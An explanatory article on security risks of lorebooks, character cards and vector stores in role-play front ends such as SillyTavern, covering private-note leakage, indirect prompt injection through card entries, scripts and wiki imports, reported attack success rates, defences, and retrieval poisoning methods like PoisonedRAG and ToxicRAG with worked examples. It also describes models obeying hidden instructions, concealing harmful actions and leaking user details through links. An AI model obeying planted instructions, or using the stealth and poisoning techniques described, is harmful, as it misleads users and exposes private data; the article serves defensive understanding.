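# Security of lorebooks and vector stores that supply context to AI characters

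## How lorebooks and vector stores add text to a character's prompt

Lorebooks and vector stores keep notes about a fictional character or world separate from the language model that plays the character. Role-play programs, companion apps and some games use them because the model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Any information it needs, such as a description of a harbour or details of last week's conversation, has to be in the prompt, the text that the program sends to the model before each reply. A prompt has limited room, so the program sends only the notes that look relevant at that moment. A lorebook selects notes by keyword, while a vector store selects them by similarity of meaning.

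Selecting notes by relevance creates security problems because relevance does not depend on who wrote a note or who may see it. A planted note can give the model false facts or instructions, and a private note can end up in a conversation with a stranger. Researchers have measured these weaknesses mainly in general document-retrieval systems and the memories of AI agents, and much less in role-play characters, so many claims about characters are inferences from the mechanisms they share with those systems.

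Fetching stored text and adding it to the prompt before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many people use the term only for vector search, but KayLikesWords, who wrote a user guide to character memory, counts an ordinary lorebook as RAG because it also picks snippets from a store and puts them in the prompt.

### The card and the prompt

The front end is the program that stores the characters, notes and chats and assembles the prompt. This section uses SillyTavern, a front end that people can run on their own computers, as its example because its manual documents the process in detail.

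A character usually comes as a character card, a shareable file that defines the character and may include a lorebook. Luker's *Character Card Basics*, part of the manual for a front end that supports these cards, describes the common format as a PNG portrait with the character's data embedded in it, so the file often looks like an ordinary picture. SillyTavern's *Characters* lists fields that include a description, a personality summary, a scenario, a first message and examples of how the character talks. A card can also replace the program's main instructions to the model. Users can import cards from a file or a web address. Other programs accept the same files, and Talemate's *Character Card Import* lists four generations of the format.

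A lorebook, which SillyTavern also calls World Info, is a set of notes, called entries, about a character or world. In *Types & Interfaces*, the reference for a software library that handles lorebook files, each entry has a list of trigger keys, the text itself, an on/off switch and a number that sets its place in the prompt. A lorebook can also include its own search settings. According to SillyTavern's *World Info*, exporting a character also saves its primary lorebook in the card, so anyone who downloads the card can get the lore too.

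SillyTavern's *Prompts* lists what the front end may combine with a user's message: main instructions, descriptions of the character and the user's role, notes about the world, relevant documents, story summaries, web search results, earlier messages and final instructions. Usually the main instructions come first, followed by the character's description with lore around it, then the chat history and the final instructions. The front end sends all of this to the model as a single request, so a stranger's note and the owner's instruction appear in the same text, with at most a role label to tell them apart.

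SillyTavern's developers tell users that a lorebook entry can insert any text they like into the prompt, not just lore. The program has no separate category for facts about the world that the model could treat only as information.

### Matching by keyword

In keyword matching, the front end searches the latest messages for each entry's keys. The scan depth sets how many messages it searches. In SillyTavern, a depth of 1 covers only the last message, and a depth of 2 covers the last two. If the front end finds a key, it copies the entry's text into the prompt but not the title or keys, so the text has to make sense without them.

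The details matter more than one might expect. SillyTavern ignores capital letters by default and matches single-word keys only as whole words, so the key "inn" fires on "the inn" but not on "dinner". It also puts each speaker's name in front of the messages it scans. An entry with the key "Mira" will therefore fire when Mira has recently spoken, even if nobody has mentioned her. An entry may demand a second keyword, or stay out when some other word is present, or sit in the prompt permanently with no key at all. It may also have a probability: the manual suggests a 1% chance of waking an Elder God whenever somebody mentions its name. (Entries can trigger one another and even start scripts, which becomes important when the entry's author is a stranger.)

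More entries may match than fit in the prompt, so a token budget caps how much lore the program inserts at once. Models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *World Info Encyclopedia*, a guide that SillyTavern's manual recommends, gives the default cap as 25% of the context, the total text the model can take in. For a model with room for 8,192 tokens, the cap is 2,048. The program inserts permanent entries first, then entries with larger order numbers. Entries whose keys appear in the chat take priority over those that only another entry has triggered. Once the budget runs out, the program inserts nothing more, even if an entry's key is in the last message. *Lorebook*, from the manual of a second front end, RisuAI, describes much the same system, in which the entries with the lowest order drop out first when the lore is too long.

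In SillyTavern, an entry with a higher order number is considered earlier for inclusion in the budget and placed nearer the end of the prompt, where, according to the manual, it has more effect on the reply. The entry's author chooses this number. By default, the program sorts the character's lore and the user's global lore together, as if they came from one file, so an author can give an entry priority over someone else's by choosing a higher number.

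Keyword matching handles paraphrase badly. KayLikesWords gives the example of an entry recording that a character likes Python, JavaScript and VB.NET, with those names among its keys. If the user asks which programming languages the character likes, the question contains none of the keys, so the one entry that answers it stays out of the prompt. More keys would help, but then entries start to overlap, and the prompt for a character with hundreds of entries fills with notes that have little to do with the conversation.

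### Matching by meaning

A vector store gets around this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a specialised model computes from a text, so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. KayLikesWords compares the result to words written on ping-pong balls and laid out on a warehouse floor, with "cat" next to "dog" and "asteroid" miles away. Large embedding models use thousands of dimensions rather than the floor's two.

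A vector store is a database that keeps embeddings of texts and returns the texts closest to a query. SillyTavern can use one for documents, lorebook entries and old chat messages. It cuts long texts into chunks and computes an embedding for each. At every turn, it computes an embedding of the most recent messages and compares it with the stored embeddings.

Vectra, the library that does the storing and searching for SillyTavern, ranks texts by cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a note's vector d,

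cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposed vectors would score below 0.

Two settings determine which of the ranked texts are added to the prompt. Top-k limits the selection to the k highest-scoring texts, and the score threshold is the minimum score a text needs to count as relevant. According to SillyTavern's *Chat Vectorization*, the default for old chat messages is to use the last two messages as the query and add the three best matches that score at least 25%. For documents, SillyTavern's *Data Bank (RAG)* recommends thresholds between 0.2 for a loose search and 0.5 for a focused one.

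In *vectors.js*, the search code in a public copy of SillyTavern's server, a search of a single collection first takes the k best texts and then discards those under the threshold. Discarded texts are not replaced, so an irrelevant or malicious text that reaches the top k displaces another text even if the threshold then removes it.

Vector matching can take the place of the keyword check for a lorebook entry, but the entry is still subject to the token budget, any probability set for it, and any filter that limits it to particular characters. Such a filter checks which character is speaking but doesn't check who the character is speaking to. An entry marked for vector matching can also still be triggered by keyword if it has keys.

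With vector retrieval, the owner of a lorebook can no longer tell from reading it when an entry will appear. SillyTavern's lorebook manual says that because retrieval depends on the embedding model, "it's impossible to predict exactly what entries will be inserted", and it recommends keywords for anyone who wants predictable results. That is good security advice too, though a keyword entry with a probability attached is also unpredictable. A reviewer can see from reading a keyword lorebook that the key "Mira" will fire all the time, but has to run searches against a vector store to check what it retrieves, and run them again after a change of embedding model, since a new model needs new embeddings.

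### Alice asks about the inn

Suppose Alice and Bob play on the same server, where both can talk to Mira, an innkeeper. The server keeps one vector store for her, with four notes. Alice asks Mira what is hidden at the inn, and the embedding model turns the question into the vector (1, 0).

| Note | Content | Who may hear it from Mira | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | A sealed door in the cellar | Any player | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |
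| N2 | Mira's smuggling | Nobody; Mira must conceal it | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |
| N3 | Bob's real name and city | Only Bob | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
| N4 | The harbour tax | Any player | (0, 1) | 0.00 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the division in the formula changes nothing. For the cellar door the sum is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80. With k = 2 and a threshold of 0.25, the search returns Bob's private note at 0.96 and the cellar door at 0.80. The front end puts both into the prompt, between Mira's description and the recent chat, and asks the model for Mira's next line.

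Bob's name and city are now in the prompt for Mira's conversation with Alice. Mira may not mention Bob, since text in the prompt does not have to appear in the reply, but only the model's behaviour keeps Alice from seeing his details.

No combination of k and threshold returns the note about the cellar door without Bob's note, because both settings select notes by score and Bob's scores higher. A threshold of 0.5, the strict end of SillyTavern's recommended range, still returns both notes. Raising the threshold to 0.9 or setting k to 1 returns only Bob's note, and setting k to 3 adds the note about smuggling.

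The smuggling note is no safer. It scored 0.60, well above the threshold, and stayed out of the prompt only because two other notes scored higher. If Bob deletes the note about himself, the smuggling note moves up to second place, and Alice's next question about the inn puts Mira's secret into the prompt. The smuggling note should stay in the store because Mira would be a poor character if she knew nothing of her own smuggling. The store therefore has to contain things that the character knows but must not tell.

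A keyword lorebook would fail differently. If the useful note about the cellar door has the keys "cellar" and "door", Alice's question matches neither, so the note is left out. If the smuggling note has the key "Mira", it is added to the prompt once Mira has spoken within the scan depth.

The vectors here are invented to keep the arithmetic short. A real embedding model might well rank the cellar door above Bob's name, depending on how the notes are worded. A note that describes Bob's name as a secret told at the inn is closer to Alice's question than one that gives only the name. The example also assumes a shared store. *vectors.js* keeps each user's vectors in that user's own folder, so this leak could happen in a service that pools its players' notes, but not in unmodified SillyTavern.

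The example also simplifies the query by using only Alice's question, whereas SillyTavern uses the last two messages by default. In a group chat, the other message may be Bob's, and it would then influence what Mira looks up for Alice.

### Who writes, who reads and who attacks

More people can write to such a store than its owner may realise. Whoever wrote an imported card has written part of the store before the first message. The owner adds notes and files, but SillyTavern also accepts web pages, transcripts of YouTube videos, search results and, with a plugin, whole Fandom wikis. Anyone who can edit the wiki can therefore put text in the store without using SillyTavern. The people in the chat also add to the store when chat vectorization is on, because the program then computes and stores a vector for every message, including the model's replies. Some add-ons write notes about the conversation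 automatically. OpenVault, a memory add-on for SillyTavern, runs in the background and tracks what happened, who was there and how relationships changed.

Reading is harder to define because there are several kinds. The front end can read everything, the model receives the text the search selected, and the person talking to the character learns what the reply reveals. OpenVault's developers complain that vector databases make characters "weirdly omniscient" because they know secrets from conversations they had no part in. The developers have a product to promote, but the arithmetic in the Mira's inn example shows how this can happen.

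A person who runs SillyTavern alone can display the finished prompt, so the added text is secret only within the story. On a hosted server, the operator can hide the prompt from players and so keep the added text secret from them. SillyTavern can compute embeddings on the user's own machine or through paid services such as OpenAI's and Cohere's. If it uses a paid service, the text of the notes is sent to the company that runs the service, which may read it.

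Four kinds of attacker follow from this, and they differ mostly in what they can touch.

An attacker who writes a shared card does so once, in advance, and never sees the conversation, but still controls the text of the entries, their keys and their place in the prompt. The obvious use is prompt injection, in which the model obeys text from an untrusted source as an instruction. A wiki editor whose page someone imports is in a similar position, but has less control over when the text appears.

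Another user of the same server, such as Bob, can repeatedly talk to Mira or add notes to the shared store, hoping that she will later retrieve the text for Alice. Planting text in a store so that it is later retrieved and changes the model's output is called poisoning. The attacker cannot edit Alice's prompt directly, so the planted text has to score well as a match for questions that Alice has not asked yet.

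A user can attack the store without write access by questioning the character. Alice, for example, is allowed to talk to Mira and can ask about the inn in fifty different ways. Each wording produces a new query vector and may retrieve a different note. If the aim is to make the system disclose its stored text, this is an extraction attack. Alice could use it to learn about Mira's smuggling and Bob's name, though she is entitled to neither.

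Someone who copies the files, perhaps by breaking into the server or finding a backup, doesn't need to go through the character or the model. *vectors.js* saves the original text of each note next to its vector, and SillyTavern keeps the result in ordinary JSON files. On a server built the same way, the thief could read Bob's name and city in a text editor.

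## Instructions hidden in shared character cards and lorebooks

Suppose Alice downloads a stranger's card for Mira, the innkeeper. One lorebook entry describes the inn's cellar and ends with an instruction to steer every guest towards a certain website. If the model follows it, the card's author has carried out a prompt injection without access to Alice's computer. Researchers call this injection indirect because the instruction arrives in material that the program fetched rather than from the person typing.

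### Why a note can work as a command

Programs can tell the model where text comes from by giving each part of a prompt a role label: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies and, in systems that fetch outside text, "tool" for that text. Developers train models to rank system text above user text and to use tool text as information without obeying it. But the label is a fairly weak clue to where text comes from.

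Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weakly models respond to labels that mark text as, for example, user input or tool output. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' words as tool output. In all four models they tested, the probe still classed those words as 76–88% user text and at most 20% tool output. Models process text that sounds like a user's request much like a real one, whatever its source.

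The same measurement predicts which attacks work. Ye and colleagues had an agent (a model that can take actions with tools) summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send away a secret file. The command stayed the same, but they framed it in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts, it succeeded 2% of the time in the group where it registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most. The highest-scoring framings all simply stated that the text came from the user.

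An injection's style also affects whether it succeeds. In another experiment, the researchers added text that imitated the model's private reasoning. Ordinary injections against web-summarising agents succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on one small model, where the rate was 26%. Adding the forged reasoning raised success rates to 56–70%. In a chat version of the attack, rewording the forged reasoning to make the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

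The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may be better at telling roles apart. Still, the attackers in these experiments had to imitate a trusted role, while someone writing a lorebook entry can often assign it one directly.

### Settings that give an entry power

In SillyTavern, an author who inserts an entry at a chosen depth in the chat also gives it the system, user or assistant role. Depth counts back from the end of the prompt, so an entry at depth 0 with the system role comes after Alice's latest message and is labelled as an operator's instruction. With the assistant role, the same text looks like something Mira has already said. The author can instead place the entry among the character's example dialogues, where planted text can demonstrate a behaviour without commanding it.

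An always-on entry is powerful but easy to spot, so a patient attacker might prefer one that activates rarely and only for targeted users. Keys can be regular expressions, which are patterns that match many possible strings. Because SillyTavern adds a hidden separator and the speaker's name to each message it scans, a pattern can match a word when the user types it but not when the character uses it. An entry can also match against the persona description that users write about themselves, which could let an author target people who describe themselves in a certain way.

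An entry with a delay of 50 cannot activate until the chat contains at least 50 messages, so Alice could test her new card for ten minutes and see nothing odd. A "sticky" entry stays active for a set number of messages after it fires and skips its probability check during that time, so an entry with a 1% chance may need to pass the check only once. RisuAI's *Lorebook* lists similar controls, including one that activates an entry regardless of every other condition.

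SillyTavern can limit an entry to background requests, which mostly come from extensions and scripts. Such an entry would change only what the extension or script gets back from the model, so Mira's visible replies would stay the same.

An entry can also keep other entries out of the prompt. If several entries with the same group label activate together, only one goes into the prompt, and by default an entry with a higher weight is more likely to be chosen. An imported entry that reuses a label from Alice's own lorebook could presumably keep her entry out of the prompt.

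An entry with an Automation ID can also start a script. If a command saved in SillyTavern's Quick Replies extension has the same ID, the program runs that command whenever the entry activates. Users write these commands in STscript, a language built from SillyTavern's chat commands. SillyTavern's *STscript Language Reference* tells them to "always inspect the scripts before executing them", but somebody else's entry can still trigger an inspected script if the IDs match.

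### What comes with the card

Some of these powers come with the card, while others depend on something that Alice has installed or switched on.

| Feature | Does the card supply it? | What Alice must have or do |
|---|---|---|
| Main and final instructions | Yes, replacing hers by default | Nothing |
| Primary lorebook, with keys, patterns and always-on entries | Yes | Nothing |
| Role, depth and delay written as decorators | Yes, inside the entry's text | Use a front end that reads decorators |
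| Find-and-replace scripts for the character | Yes | Have the built-in Regex extension active |
| Script linked to an Automation ID | No, the ID at most | Have a saved command with the same ID |
| Additional lorebooks and attached documents | No | Add them herself |
| Vector matching | No, a marker on the entry at most | Switch it on and choose an embedding model |
| Web search and other tools | No | Set up an extension that provides them |

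The first row matters most for defence. Docs.rs' *chara_card 0.3.1*, the documentation for a card-handling library, restates the rule in version 2 of the card format that a program must, by default, replace the user's main prompt and final instructions with the card's own. If Alice has used her main prompt to tell the model to distrust instructions in lore, importing the Mira card can remove that protection unless the card's author included a placeholder for the original prompt.

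Decorators, introduced in version 3 of the format, are lines at the start of an entry's text that set its role, depth or timing. According to *Lorebooks & Decorators*, motioneffector's card library moves these lines into a separate list when it reads a card, leaving only the ordinary text in the content field. A review screen that shows only that field would display, for example, a harmless paragraph about a tower but not the line that gives it the system role. The common entry format described in motioneffector's *Types & Interfaces* has no field for an Automation ID, but it has one for program-specific data, which could hold almost anything.

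Find-and-replace scripts make review harder still. SillyTavern's *Regex* describes "scoped" scripts, which apply to one character and are saved in that character's card. They can change lorebook entries as the program inserts them. A script can also apply only to the outgoing prompt, so that the model receives different text from what the user sees. Alice could read and approve every entry in Mira's lorebook without seeing the text the model will receive. The manual does not specify whether SillyTavern asks for permission before importing a card with such a script.

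SillyTavern's tools come from extensions. SillyTavern's *Development and Automation* describes the default package as a bare platform that users extend with additions such as function calling, which lets the model trigger an extension's functions. By contrast, the *Character Card Developer Guide* for Luker, another front end, lists functions that let a card's own code edit or delete messages, request new replies and rewrite the character's main instructions. Because such a card contains code, users should treat it as a program.

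### From a wiki page to Mira's secret

An attacker may not need to write the card. SillyTavern can connect its document store to its lorebooks, so that words on a public web page determine which private entries reach the model. For example, if Alice has a lorebook entry on Mira's smuggling and adds a fan wiki for background, the wiki's text could determine whether the model receives that entry.

1. Alice scrapes the wiki into SillyTavern's document store. Without a filter on article titles, the scraper takes every page, including one that an unknown editor changed last week.
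2. She has switched on vector storage for files, which is off by default. Her question about the inn retrieves a passage from the changed page. (The editor has to make it rank highly, which is a separate problem.)
3. SillyTavern inserts the passage into the prompt. Because Alice has ticked "Include in World Info Scanning", it also searches the passage for lorebook keys.
4. The passage mentions smugglers, and "smugglers" is a key of Mira's secret entry. The secret goes into the prompt, although nobody in the chat has mentioned smuggling.
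5. With recursive scanning on, SillyTavern searches the text of the secret entry too. It names the harbour master, which activates the harbour master's entry, and so on until nothing new matches or the program reaches its step limit or token budget.

The editor has now influenced which entries are selected, though they cannot edit those entries and perhaps cannot read them. If the lorebook came from a public card, they can download the same card and learn its keys. They could fill the wiki passage with keys for trivial entries, which would use up the lore budget and leave out the entry that Alice needed. If an activated entry has an Automation ID that matches a saved command, the wiki page has also helped to start a script.

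The front end's own matching rules cause this chain, so it would happen even with a model that resisted every injection, although such a model would ignore a command written in the passage itself. The chain follows from the documented settings rather than from a demonstrated attack. It requires several choices by Alice, but someone who enjoys building an elaborate world could easily make all of them.

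### Why a filter cannot remove every instruction

A filter that deletes anything resembling an instruction from imported entries would ruin many good lorebooks, because legitimate entries also contain instructions. *Lorebook guide*, a tutorial for character authors, recommends using entries "to give instructions at system depth" and attaching temporary directions to particular phrases. SillyTavern's own example of a regular-expression key activates an "entry/instruction" when a character talks about the weather.

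Mira's legitimate entry might include instructions that she must never admit to smuggling and should change the subject when a guest asks about the cellar. An injection is also an instruction to the model, perhaps with a condition attached, and may involve concealing something. Instructions to hide information from the user, which would be suspicious in an office assistant, are normal in a detective story.

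A filter can also miss malicious entries, because an attacker may not need a command. An entry can state as a fact of the world that every traveller registers at a certain web address, and Mira will pass that on because the lore presents it as true.

A better test is whether an entry gives directions about anything outside the story. Directions about Mira's tone or secrets belong in a lorebook, but directions about real web addresses, files, tools or the user's personal details usually do not. This test would still make mistakes, since a game may have a legitimate website and a companion may have good reason to ask a user's name. Flagging such entries for a person to read seems more realistic than deleting them automatically.

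### When the model only writes text

If the model has no tools, an injection can change only what the model writes. Mira might insult Alice, spoil the plot, give false advice or recommend the attacker's website. If Alice confides in Mira as a companion, bad advice can do real harm. The card's author could obtain private details from the conversation only if the model put them in a web address and Alice followed the link, or her front end automatically loaded the address as an image.

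Models differ widely in how often they obey hidden instructions. Of the available experiments, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) is the closest to this situation, because its models only had to write documents. The researchers hid instructions in synthetic source documents and asked five models to produce compliance paperwork from them. The average attack success rate was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 83.8% for Mistral-7B, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

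Sonnet 5's results varied widely by type of instruction. Instructions to override the task never worked on it, and instructions to leak data worked 2% of the time, so some other types must have worked at rates well above its average. The researchers did not check whether the models' ordinary output was correct.

The three weakest models are small and old, but people can run models like them on a home computer. Someone who role-plays with a model of that size would be wise to assume that it will follow any instruction in a card.

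None of these experiments used character cards, so their figures can't be used as a success rate for Mira. If anything, instructions in a card should be more effective than a hidden line in a document, because a role-play model is supposed to follow the card and the entry may be sent with the system role.

### When the model has tools or web access

A character that obeys instructions hidden in a card can act on them if it has tools. Simon Willison, a programmer who has tracked prompt injection for years, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta". A companion that remembers intimate conversations, uses an imported card and can browse the web has all three. In *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison recounts a July 2026 attack of this kind on Claude's chat service. Claude's browsing tool blocked addresses that the model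 had made up but allowed it to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got the model to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing links. Anthropic later removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest test of agents covered here, a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%, and success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both took a harmful action and concealed it. Participants could see the full conversation, which made their task easier than a card author's.

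*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models a command line and 40 realistic computing tasks, then hid instructions in files, terminal output and other material the agents read as they worked. In 26,220 runs without defences, the hidden instructions influenced the agents' actions 19.6% of the time on average, and 41.9% of the time for the worst model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but this figure is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short.

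A user might not notice the attack on GPT-5. The hidden instruction succeeded in 26.3% of its runs, but the model still finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often treating the planted command as part of the task. Open refusals were rare for every model, at 1% or less.

These rates also depend on the program around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% still worked. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found that xAI's models were the most vulnerable, followed by Qwen's and Meta's, while attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon almost never worked. Adding variations of each attack produced more successes but a lower success rate, because many variations were weak.

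Newer systems can resist such attacks much better. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's automatic mode, in a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In a separate public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running the older Opus 4.6, and nobody extracted the secret it held.

A card author can privately try hundreds of wordings against a popular model and publish only the one that works. Everyone who uses the card with that model then gets the successful version, possibly in every prompt. These averages don't account for that selection, so they don't give Alice the most useful figure, which would be the success rate of the best attack on her particular setup.

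Some people already load character cards into agents with tools. ClawHub's *sillytavern-cards* is an automated security audit of an add-on that imports characters into OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can use files and other tools. The add-on writes the card's instructions into the assistant's core identity file and the card's lorebook into long-term memory. In "Soul" mode, the character keeps all the assistant's tools, so a stranger's card can become lasting instructions for an assistant that can delete files. The audit identifies this route for injection but does not demonstrate an attack. It recommends chat mode for untrusted cards.

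### How well the defences work

Review at import can catch a crude injection if the reviewer sees the raw card and checks the decorators, scoped scripts, roles, depths and delays as well as the prose. Chatting with the character is a poor substitute because some entries stay inactive until the fiftieth message. Others activate only when another entry triggers them, so typing their key into the chat does nothing. A front end could help by switching off every unusual setting on import and asking the user to restore the ones they want.

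Researchers have paid little attention to defending this stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences. Of the attack papers, 42 dealt with planting material before retrieval, but only four of the defence papers dealt mainly with protecting the store. Xu and colleagues point out that training the model or detecting injections may reduce harm after bad text arrives but does not keep it out of the store.

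Automatic classifiers can't dependably replace a human reviewer. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable and attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average. Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two models built to flag unsafe text, lowered that rate only to about 44%. They were designed for chat and missed many commands embedded in files.

Moving imported entries out of the system role is worth doing, but the results from Ye and colleagues suggest the benefit will be modest. If user-like text still registers as user text under a tool label, changing an entry's label from system to user will not make the model treat it as mere information. They also found that the later text appears, the less it registers as system text, even with a system label. Yet according to SillyTavern's manual, late entries have more influence on the reply. Both can be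 true, since recent text may affect the next line whatever role the model assigns to it, so a cautious front end should restrict an entry's insertion depth as well as its role.

Marking text as data did better in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Putting source labels around each piece of outside material lowered attack success by 32.5 percentage points, to about 26%. Explicit instructions to ignore commands in such material lowered it to 14.3%. Paraphrasing the material was unreliable and made two models more vulnerable.

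The explicit instructions reduced ordinary task completion by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B but raised it by 42.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In role-play, a model that treats every entry as data may also ignore the author's direction that Mira should guard her secret. A front end could put background lore in a marked block and keep approved directions elsewhere. It would also have to remove copies of its own markers from imported text, or a planted note could use one to make the block appear to end early. The protective instructions also have to be somewhere the card cannot replace them.

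Disabling automation is more reliable because it does not depend on the model. Alice can clear Automation IDs from imported entries, turn off scoped scripts and untick the option that scans retrieved documents for keys. Setting SillyTavern's maximum recursion steps to 1 stops entries from activating one another. She loses some effects, but a wiki page can no longer trigger a chain of entries in her lorebook.

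Limiting tools works on the same principle. Willison explains that OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts outgoing network requests, which makes it harder for an injection to send data away but doesn't stop it from distorting the answer. He also describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code with Opus 5, published weeks after the test with 720 failures. Rehberger reported that it worked 80% of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and ran code that loaded a malicious file, without obeying a hidden instruction, so better resistance to prompt injection would not necessarily have stopped the attack. Rehberger advises running such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or private files. For a character like Mira, it is simpler to provide no tools at all, since playing an innkeeper rarely requires running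 commands.

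## Planting notes that vector search will retrieve

If players can add notes to the server's shared vector store, Bob can try to make Mira mislead Alice without writing Mira's card or hiding a command in it. He can add a false fact about the inn, and the search may put it in the prompt the next time Alice asks. His note contains no command for a filter to catch, and it may work better than a command would. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted both kinds of text for the same questions. The false facts produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time, and the commands 62%.

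### The retrieval and adoption conditions

For a planted note to work, the search must rank it in the top k for the target question, and the model must then adopt its claim instead of ignoring it or using another note's claim. Zou and colleagues call the second requirement the "generation condition". *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 papers, also treats an attack as complete only when it meets both conditions.

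Zou and colleagues tested the two parts of a planted text separately. The search returned bare copies of the target question every time, but the attacker's answer appeared in only 3% of replies because the copies contained no answer. Passages that argued for the false answer without repeating the question made up about half of what the search returned, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. Joining the two parts raised both figures to about 97%.

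On a second set of questions, HotpotQA, the passages alone succeeded every time because they already resembled the questions closely enough. A fluent false note on the right subject may therefore need no engineering. Bob could add one without knowing what an embedding is, or by honest mistake.

### How PoisonedRAG builds a text

PoisonedRAG, first posted in 2024, is the attack that most later papers use as a benchmark. Each planted text starts with a part written to get the text retrieved, followed by a part written to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer.

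Zou and colleagues first had GPT-4 write I, a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer. They then gave a model only that passage and the question. If the model did not give the false answer, they tried again. On average this took between one and three attempts.

How they wrote S depended on what the attacker knew. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot inspect or query the embedding model, so S is simply the target question, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the embedding model and changes the words of S to maximise

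sim(E(Q), E(S + I))

where Q is the question, E gives a text's embedding, and S + I is the two parts joined. This took about 26 seconds per text.

The main test used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. With five planted texts per question and k = 5, the black-box version succeeded 88–97% of the time across eight models, and the white-box version 94–99%. Having the embedding model therefore helped the attacker only a little. All eight models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

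Those rates were high largely because the attacker planted five texts and the search returned five, so the model often received nothing else. Success fell when the search returned more texts than the attacker had planted. But even at k = 50, when at most a tenth of the retrieved texts were planted, the black-box attack worked 41% of the time. The size of the store mattered much less. In a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions.

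### A false note about the cellar

In the earlier example, Alice's question about what is hidden at the inn has the vector (1, 0), and the search returns the two best-matching notes. Suppose Bob adds a note, opening with a similar question and then writing that Mira filled the cellar with rubble years ago. The note's vector is (0.99, 0.14).

| Note | Similarity to the question | In the prompt at k = 2? |
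|---|---|---|
| Bob's false note about the cellar | 0.99 | Yes |
| Bob's real name and city | 0.96 | Yes |
| The sealed door in the cellar | 0.80 | No |
| Mira's smuggling | 0.60 | No |
| The harbour tax | 0.00 | No |

The true note is still in the store, but the false one has taken its place in the prompt, so the model has only the false account of the cellar.

Changing the search settings doesn't help much. A threshold of 0.97 would remove every note except the false one. With k = 3, the search also returns the note about the sealed door, and the model has to choose between two contradictory notes. With k = 4, the prompt also includes the note about Mira's smuggling.

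If the operator moves Bob's personal details to a separate store, the search at k = 2 returns one false note and one true one. Bob then plants a second false note, worded differently, with a similarity of 0.98, which again pushes the note about the sealed door out of the results. An attacker who can plant k notes that all score higher than the legitimate ones controls everything the search returns. With SillyTavern's default of three matches for old chat messages, the attacker would need three such notes.

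### Succeeding with one note

Five new notes about the same cellar would look odd in a store of forty, so later attacks try to use only one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, in which the attacker plants only one text per question. The text describes the correct answer as outdated and the false answer as current.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by planting a short story. The story first states the accepted answer, then describes invented events that overturned it, and finally lists authorities that supposedly agree. For Mira's inn, such a note might say that the cellar once had a sealed door, describe a flood, and cite the harbour master and the builders' guild. The attacker's program tests each draft on a language model and revises it up to twice if the model does not give the false answer.

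ToxicRAG, limited to one text, succeeded against four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG, with the same limit, succeeded on only 30–46% of questions from Natural Questions.

On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG changed far more answers than PoisonedRAG, even though one of its planted texts ranked first for only 47% of questions, compared with 90% for PoisonedRAG. Once a note is in the prompt, its exact rank may matter less than a convincing reason to believe it, though Lu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

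Their retrieval figures deserve some suspicion. The store for Natural Questions contained only 115–127 genuine passages, and they added 100 planted ones, one for each question. Planted texts therefore made up nearly half the store and 47% of the search results, about the share a random draw would give. The measure also counted any planted text as a hit, even one written for a different question.

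The success rates are also uncertain because each comes from a single run. With the same listed settings, the attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 88% of the time in the main experiment and 71% in a later comparison of embedding models. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over its strongest rival, which was between 0 and 11 points.

### Getting past a reranker

Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results before they reach the prompt. The embedding model encodes the question and each note separately, while the reranker processes them together, so it can detect a note that shares the question's words but fits the question badly.

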